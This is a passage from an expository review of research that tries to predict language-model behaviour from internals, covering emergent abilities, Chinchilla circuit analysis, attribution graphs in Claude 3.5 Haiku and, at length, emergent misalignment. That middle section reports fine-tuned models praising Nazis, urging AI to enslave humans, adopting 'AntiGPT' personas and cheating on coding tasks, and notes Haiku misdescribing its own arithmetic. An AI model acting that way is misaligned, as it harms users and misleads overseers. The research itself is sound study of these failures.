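Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of open models. Given a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, it predicts later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* covers graduate-level science and competitive programming, on which earlier methods had not been tried.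 It aims only to rank models, using the probabilities they assign to the steps of expert solutions.

All these forecasts are behavioural. Researchers collect answers and probabilities from existing models, relate them to the amount of compute or data, and extend the trend. They may count the parameters, but they do not examine what the parameters compute. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI did something similar before it finished GPT-4, predicting the model's results on a set of programming problems from those of models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The success of such forecasts supports the study of behaviour, but mainly for developers, who can train a series of smaller models and keep the scores, whereas an outsider with access only to the finished closed model has no smaller models to extrapolate from.

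### When the same training gives different abilities

Forecasting abilities from size also assumes that two models of the same size, trained in the same way, will have the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small models from hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will see a sudden jump in ability when a run happens to land in the successful group.

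The same thing happened with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Only some versions learned to answer in the required format. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters did. The smaller models still fell into two distinct groups when the researchers measured loss, which has no threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) had also found that MMLU performance jumped once a model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level, and that the jump persisted under the Brier score.

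Nobody can afford to train a large model 80 times, so resetting a few layers serves as a rough substitute. If the result holds for the largest models, a forecast based on size can at best give the probability that the next model will have learned a given skill.

The weights might provide a better forecast, because they reflect what happened in a particular training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of models as they gained an ability in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia, a family of open models with weights saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this,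 but all the models with 160 million parameters or more did. They learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned earlier on average.

For each model, the researchers compared the attention heads in two successive saved copies, one from before the ability appeared and one from after. Attention heads determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In the earlier copy, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly, while in the later copy some attended to the previous token and others to the token that the model had to copy. When the researchers imposed the later attention patterns on just 16 heads in the earlier copy, it could do most of what the later copy did.

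This is strong evidence about the cause, since the researchers changed only the attention patterns. The method is less useful for prediction, because the patterns came from the later copy. Someone who had only the earlier copy would not have known which patterns to insert, or whether further training would produce them. Baherwani and colleagues come closer to prediction by using artificial tasks in which they know the correct pattern in advance. In these tasks, a pattern is harder to learn when the input is longer, and also when the pattern involves a moderate share of the earlier tokens rather than very few or nearly all of them. These findings could help forecast which skills will come late, although they concern the structure of a task rather than the weights of a particular model.

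### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The second surprise, emergent misalignment, is misbehaviour that spreads far beyond the subject of the training that caused it. Despite the similar name, it has nothing to do with a model's size. Betley and colleagues reported it in early 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. As The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of programming help in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. When asked about other things, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, the models sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis.

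Later studies have reused the original questions and scoring. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the model answers most questions 100 times, and GPT-4o grades every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. The coherence grade is necessary because fine-tuning can damage a model, and incoherent text may look sinister by accident. Repetition matters because most answers are harmless. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a news story on a company blog, reports that about 20% of fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to non-coding questions were misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a repetition with general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, in which the rate was low but the misaligned answers covered a wide range of subjects.

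Betley and colleagues used several controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure answers, but with the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate educational purpose, did not become broadly misaligned either. This suggests that what matters is the apparent intention behind the code. The researchers also compared the model trained on insecure code with "jailbroken" models, which have lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to The Decoder, it refused such requests much more often than a jailbroken model but did worse on several tests of misalignment, including one for deception, so its safety training had not simply worn off.

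Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers to check whether others would have expected this, according to their account, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). They gave the researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Mixing in results that never happened was a good precaution, because almost any finding seems obvious to people who know it is true. The respondents judged written descriptions and did not examine a model, so the survey shows only that informed people did not expect the effect from what they knew about language models. The weights may still have contained signs of it.

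GPT-4o is a closed model, and Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's commercial interface. They could choose the training data and read the answers, but could not see the weights or activations. Fine-tuning gave them more than black-box access, and they could not have made the discovery with prompts alone, because the misaligned model did not exist until they trained it. Otherwise their method was behavioural. They varied the training data, asked the same questions and compared the answers.

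### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who could look inside GPT-4o, first reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o generate thousands of questions with bad answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the matching sets of correct advice did not. One model trained only on bad advice about cars, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that was given no examples of bad advice, only a higher reward when its own answers were wrong. Because a reward is a single number and carries little information, the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already present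 in the model.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. The search went as follows:

1. Record how active each feature is on 44 test questions, before and after the bad training.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Use each one as a steering vector. Add it to the activations of the original GPT-4o and see whether the model misbehaves, then subtract it from the misaligned models and see whether they improve.
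4. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect, and find out what kind of text activates them.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the characters who would write such code, because this fits the new data well. Those characters also have opinions about money, power and human beings, so the model's answers change on those subjects too.

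Steering in both directions shows that this is more than a correlation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and weakening features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web pages for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on different harmful data and finds that three of the five most important attention heads are the same in all of them.

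The explanation is still incomplete. Different sets of bad advice led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues think that a full account may require circuits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists the persona as one of three competing explanations. Another is the intention implied by the training data, which fits the educational control very well, and the third is based on properties of the training process. The studies behind these explanations use different models and data, so their results do not show which of the three is correct.

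Wang and colleagues also found a clue that required no access to activations. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers during training sometimes mentioned a new identity in their chains of thought, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Someone who could only read this text might have guessed the persona explanation, but could not have tested it by steering.

### Does the effect need a large model?

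Turner and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters within months of the first report of it, which covered GPT-4o and a model with 32 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter models make emergent misalignment weaker support than it first seemed for the premise that many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers stayed coherent. That is twice the rate in the news story about GPT-4o, but Turner's team used different training data, such as bad medical advice, and was trying to make the effect as strong as possible.

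A university laboratory can download a fourteen-billion-parameter model, fine-tune it and study its activations. The effect therefore gives little support to the idea that the behaviour most worth studying is out of reach of mechanistic analysis, although a model of that size literally fits the premise of "billions" of parameters.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) complicates this. It tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity correlated with model size at 0.67. If each model counts once, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.90, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain. The effect also tended to appear late in training, after the models had learned the task, and stopping early usually prevented it. The results may be compatible if small models become misaligned when researchers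 choose the data carefully, and very large ones do so more readily. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about both sets of results, because it found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly influenced whether models became misaligned and whether they recovered.

Small models capable of emergent misalignment were available before 2025, and anyone could have examined their weights. But researchers started to look for it in small models only after a behavioural experiment on larger models had revealed it.

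### Prediction before the fact

Wang and colleagues found a case where an internal measurement revealed a problem before the behavioural test did. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad when the bad examples were health advice, and once 75% was bad when they were insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the test score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

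This could be a very useful alarm for a developer. It is a weaker example of predicting behaviour from a model's internals, because the researchers knew which feature to watch only after finding it in models that were already misaligned, using questions that brought out the misbehaviour. When they ranked the features by their activity on the training data alone, without those questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they do not know whether they could have picked out the harmful ones without a behavioural test. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because the fine-tuning was short and the change in behaviour was large and obvious.

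Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to a real forecast. They recorded a model's activations on the test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is some evidence against the premise about complexity, since the information was in the model before the behaviour existed. But learning which activations go with bad answers requires scores from models that are already misaligned. Researchers can therefore use the method to predict which questions will get misaligned answers only if they already know that this kind of training causes misalignment.

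Measurements of the weights have been worse at predicting misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and the size of the training signals, for signs that misalignment was about to begin. These measurements sometimes shifted, but not reliably when behaviour changed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to judge the training data instead of examining the model's internals. The judge rates, among other things, whether the examples teach a coherent bad character and whether they reflect a broad attitude or a narrow mistake. These criteria come from earlier experiments on misaligned models, so this forecast also depends on behaviour already observed.

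Nobody predicted either surprise from a model's weights. For emergent abilities, the useful forecasts come from the scores of smaller models, and the best internal account needs a copy of the model that already has the ability. Internal analysis has gone further with emergent misalignment, identifying features that control the behaviour and picking up warning signs that a standard behavioural test missed. Both results depended on an earlier behavioural experiment. The premise about complexity would be seriously weakened if researchers took a model and a new set of training data, predicted a surprising side effect from the model's internals alone, and then found it in the model's answers.

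## Tracing how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions

Until 2023, most circuit analysis of language models used small ones. In one of the most detailed examples, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper identified 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name (John), turn attention away from it and copy the other name (Mary) into the answer.

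In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model nearly 600 times as large. Much stronger models have since replaced Chinchilla, but few studies test so directly whether mechanistic analysis scales.

### An ability the smaller models lacked

The researchers chose questions from the MMLU exam because the smaller Chinchilla models could not answer them in the usual format. They scored each model in two ways. The first checked whether the model gave the correct letter (A, B, C or D) a higher probability than the other three. The second ignored the letters and scored the model on the text of the answers. Guessing would get 25% right.

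| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of the answer, but not when scored on its letter. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that it had some of the relevant knowledge but could not do the last step of matching an answer to its letter. To check this, they wrote questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to the word fragment "concent", where one option is "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not to pick the right one.

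This looks like an emergent ability, though researchers dispute whether such abilities are real. Lieberum and colleagues say in a footnote that the skill probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is hard for a neural network to learn. Later evidence supports them. They needed a 70-billion-parameter model to study this behaviour, but Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a laptop, could answer by letter well above chance on three sets of questions. They also followed Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its training. On questions that contained their own answers ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, with no change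 in the model's size.

### From the residual stream to a letter

Chinchilla has 80 layers. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model, gives the length of this list. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. A layer contains 64 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

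An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that token, and the more of that token's value the head adds to the residual stream at the current position. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability.

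Since the components all add to the same stream, researchers can split the final logits into a contribution from each one. This is direct logit attribution. If *f* is a component's output at the last token, *W* is the unembedding matrix and *r* is the root mean square of the final residual stream, the component's direct contribution is

Δ = *W f* / *r*

A component that raises the logits of all four letters equally doesn't affect which letter scores highest, so Lieberum and colleagues subtracted each component's average contribution across the four letters from its contribution to each one. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of A, 1 to D and 0.5 each to B and C. The average is 1, so its net effect is +1 for A, 0 for D and −0.5 each for B and C. One run of the model on a question gives these figures for every component.

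The researchers averaged the results over 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well. A few components had fairly large effects, and many more had small ones. Less than 1% of the model's components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

Direct attribution misses any influence that passes through later components. To include it, the researchers used activation patching:

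1. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is, say, C, and save the activations.
2. Run it on another question, whose answer is A, and replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the logits move towards C.

The change is the component's total effect, direct and indirect. When the researchers patched all 45 components at once, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question, although it was given the second. This is much stronger evidence than the attribution scores alone, because the researchers changed only the output of those components.

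Finally, they looked at which tokens the 32 heads attended to, and sorted the heads into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer.
- "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

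The groups overlap. The role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention patterns and their position near the end of the network. A single-letter head cannot follow a general rule on its own, so Chinchilla's good score comes only partly from components that pick out the right answer.

### How the correct letter heads work

The model can only pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a list of options, the letter B comes before the text of answer B, so nothing the model computes at the letter can depend on that text. But the "correct letter" heads attend to the letters, not to the texts. This suggests that earlier components have already identified the answer, and that the heads only look up its letter.

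Lieberum and colleagues traced the lookup backwards to head 18 in layer 24, which they call a content gatherer. This head attends from the last token of the prompt to the end of the correct answer's text. It has little direct effect on the logits but a very large total effect, because its output shapes the queries of the correct letter heads. Each query then represents which option has been selected, and the key at each letter represents that letter's place in the list. The correct letter heads attend to the letter whose key best matches the query and raise its logit. A large, scattered set of MLPs supplies the information about which letter is which.

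Each query and key consists of 128 numbers. After subtracting the averages, the researchers compressed each one to three numbers with singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The heads worked as well on ordinary questions after this compression as before it. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D sit near the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query usually points towards the corner for the right answer.

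In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found a similar sequence in two newer, smaller open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to read the winning answer from the activations, then shuffled the letters without changing the order of the answer texts. Just after the last option, a probe could read the position of the winning text, but the new letter became readable only later, near the point where the model had to answer. The models seem to choose the content first, then convert it into a letter. This fits the account of Chinchilla and suggests that the choice comes before the prompt asks for an answer.

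### Where the explanation failed

If the three numbers simply represented "the Nth item in a list", the choice of labels should not matter. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. The compressed heads still worked when the researchers removed the introductory sentence or replaced the line breaks with full stops or semicolons. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

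So the heads use something like an option's position in the list, mixed with something specific to the usual letters. The researchers tried to describe the heads in a few lines of code, but could not find a description that was both simple and faithful. They expected the missing details to matter for odd cases, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found a possible clue in the Olmo and Qwen models. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, these models at first favoured A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in late layers.

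A second problem was that the two measures of a component's importance often conflicted. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. For questions where B was correct, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching them in moved the model away from the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues had no explanation for this. They considered using total effects to remove false positives from their list but dropped the idea because the results were so erratic.

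Part of the disagreement may come from how large models respond to damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completes factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later layer often partly compensated by increasing its own contribution. Late MLPs also tended to suppress the model's leading answer, and did so less when an earlier layer was removed. A component can therefore contribute a lot to an answer even if removing it makes little difference. Small models also compensate for damage. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

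The study supports different conclusions for the three meanings of "scales". The procedure ran on a 70-billion-parameter model, where attribution, patching and attention patterns all worked. It took a lot of labour, though. One of the researchers had to redesign much of the software before it could handle large models, colleagues adapted DeepMind's systems for the project, and the team called the manual sorting of components very labour-intensive. The explanation was only partly valid. It covered the synthetic questions and ordinary questions labelled A to D in a few subjects, but did not reliably predict what the heads would do when the labels changed.

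Explanations of models smaller than Chinchilla often fail in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used an automatic method to find circuits for variants of the same task in GPT-2 small, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They then tested each circuit on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

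In one of these tasks, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in a given box. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for the first object in the list that reproduced 93% of Qwen's performance on that object, but only 27% on the eighth. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred both ways in 3 of 10 pairs, so even in the smallest model an explanation could fail to carry over to a slightly different prompt.

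Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can pass the standard test without describing one shared mechanism. They mixed two unrelated tasks, such as addition and finding objects in boxes, and ran the usual search. It returned one circuit that performed well on both tasks but was made up mostly of parts from each task's separate circuit. A researcher who saw only the good score might look for a common method that does not exist.

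### Counting the components

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 156 components. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200. The number of pairs among *n* components is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of *n*.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 5,200 | 33 |
| Pairs of components | 12,090 | 13,517,400 | 1,118 |
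| Questions in a 200-question behavioural test | 200 | 200 | 1 |

These figures are for a single token position and would be much higher for a whole prompt, because the same head can do different things at different tokens. Splitting the MLPs into single neurons raises them further. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs. The behavioural test takes more compute per answer on the larger model, but needs no more questions.

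The number of pairs makes the mechanistic task look harder than it is, because researchers rarely have to test them all. Direct attribution ranks every component in one run per question, and in Chinchilla only 45 stood out. Those 45 form 990 pairs, compared with 325 for the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit. The ratio between the two models falls from more than 1,000 to about three. (The comparison is generous to Chinchilla, since its 45 components cover mainly the end of the circuit, and the GPT-2 circuit runs from the names in the prompt to the answer.)

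This shortcut works only if the initial ranking doesn't miss any important components. Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching, a faster substitute for activation patching. It estimates a component's total effect by multiplying the change in the component's activation by the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change in that activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component, and researchers can then check the highest-ranked ones with activation patching.

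The estimates can miss components in two ways. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change makes almost no difference, even though a large one might. If a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel out, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues reduced both errors and devised a statistical check for large effects that the ranking might still miss.

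Better estimates have since reduced the computing needed for the search. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components, measure the error in their quick estimates, and use the typical error to correct the rest. With the same amount of computing, this reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with only checking the highest estimates. They tested it on models of up to 32 billion parameters with tens of thousands of components per layer. The computing problem therefore looks manageable, at least for simple tasks in which few components matter. These methods find the important components, but researchers still have to work out what each one does, which proved difficult in the Chinchilla study.

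### Using mechanisms to predict answers

An explanation's failure on new labels is only weak evidence for the premise about complexity, because a better explanation might succeed. Two studies from 2025 have come closer to making such predictions.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small models on simple artificial tasks where more than one rule fit the training data, but the rules gave different answers on unfamiliar inputs. From the models' attention patterns on familiar data alone, the researchers could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs. Yet when they disabled these patterns, they found that some patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. An attention pattern can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

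Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used components with a known causal role, and worked with full-sized language models. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar kind of prompt would be correct. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, goes as follows for MMLU:

1. Start from an existing account of how the model does the task. Here, following Wiegreffe and colleagues, the model first works out the position of the right option and then gives its label.
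2. Using questions that the model answers correctly, find the directions in its activations that represent this position.
3. When the model answers a new question, copy the contents of those directions into its runs on several familiar questions.
4. If the answers to the familiar questions change as the account says they should, predict that the answer to the new question is correct.

The researchers tested this on five tasks, including the Mary-and-John sentences, judging whether a price falls within a range, and naming the country a city is in. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate, such as adding spelling mistakes or labelling the options Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. For comparison, they used the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly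 chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| MMLU with a fifth option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Ordinary MMLU questions | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is evidence against a strong version of the complexity premise, because when the prompts became unfamiliar, researchers could often predict the model's mistakes better from the known mechanism than from its output probabilities. The advantage was largest where researchers understood the task best. There was no advantage on ordinary MMLU questions, probably because the account covers only how the model chooses an option,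 not the knowledge of law or algebra behind the choice.

The method also works only with a mechanism that someone has already found, and it predicts only whether an answer will be right. It could not have predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that predicting a system's behaviour in advance is harder than monitoring it, and that it is well beyond current methods to prove mathematically that a large general model will behave as intended on every input.

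Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On the city task, with ordinary prompts, they also tested a 13-billion-parameter model, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and confidence scored at most 0.649. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, they reported only the confidence scores because they lacked the computing power to run the simulation.

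## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Chinchilla study treated attention heads and MLPs as its units, although one head or MLP can do different things on different prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers on breaking a model into much smaller pieces and tracing how those pieces affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

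### Superposition and features

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them less natural as units than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

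The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in its activations, spread over many neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Later layers read a concept by measuring how far the activation points in that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two false ones. If the first two concepts are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come through at half strength. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, and a passage of text usually involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

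A sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, is meant to undo this. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *a* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as *Da*. Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* to make *Da* close to *x* while keeping most entries of *a* at zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers name it by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

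This lists the features present at one point in the model, but doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that such a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so circuits built from these features can become too large to handle. A transcoder avoids this problem because it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons.

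Ameisen and colleagues went a step further with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output of layer 3, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃ *a*₁ + *D*₂₃ *a*₂ + *D*₃₃ *a*₃

where *a*₁ is the list of active features in layer 1 and *D*₁₃ holds the weights from those features to layer 3. This shortens the chains that a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. It may also hide something real, since Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other from layer to layer in the original model.

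### A replacement for the model

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. They first tested this on a small 18-layer model, using 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. For Haiku they trained up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model, so the approximation was worse for Haiku even with three times as many features.

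A substitute that often gives a different answer cannot explain the original's. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. At every layer, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. This difference is an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. Fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their recorded values.

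The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

With these values fixed, features affect one another linearly. A source feature with activation *a* contributes *a* × *w* to a target feature, where *w* is the weight from the source to the target. For example, a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. The attribution graph shows them as arrows running from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the answer.

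Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
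| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could handle all the kinds of group they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

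The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the original prompt with the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

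The swap is strong evidence for the Texas step because it led to a specific answer that was not in the prompt. A behavioural researcher could establish that Haiku can name the state Dallas is in and the capital of Texas, but would find it much harder to show that the model used both facts on this occasion.

Another example concerns when Haiku chooses a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually rewording the rest of the line to fit. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder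 may lack features for some words.

A model can describe its own method incorrectly. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92 while another determines that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Researchers who relied on such explanations would have reported the wrong mechanism, though they could measure how often Haiku adds correctly without knowing the mechanism.

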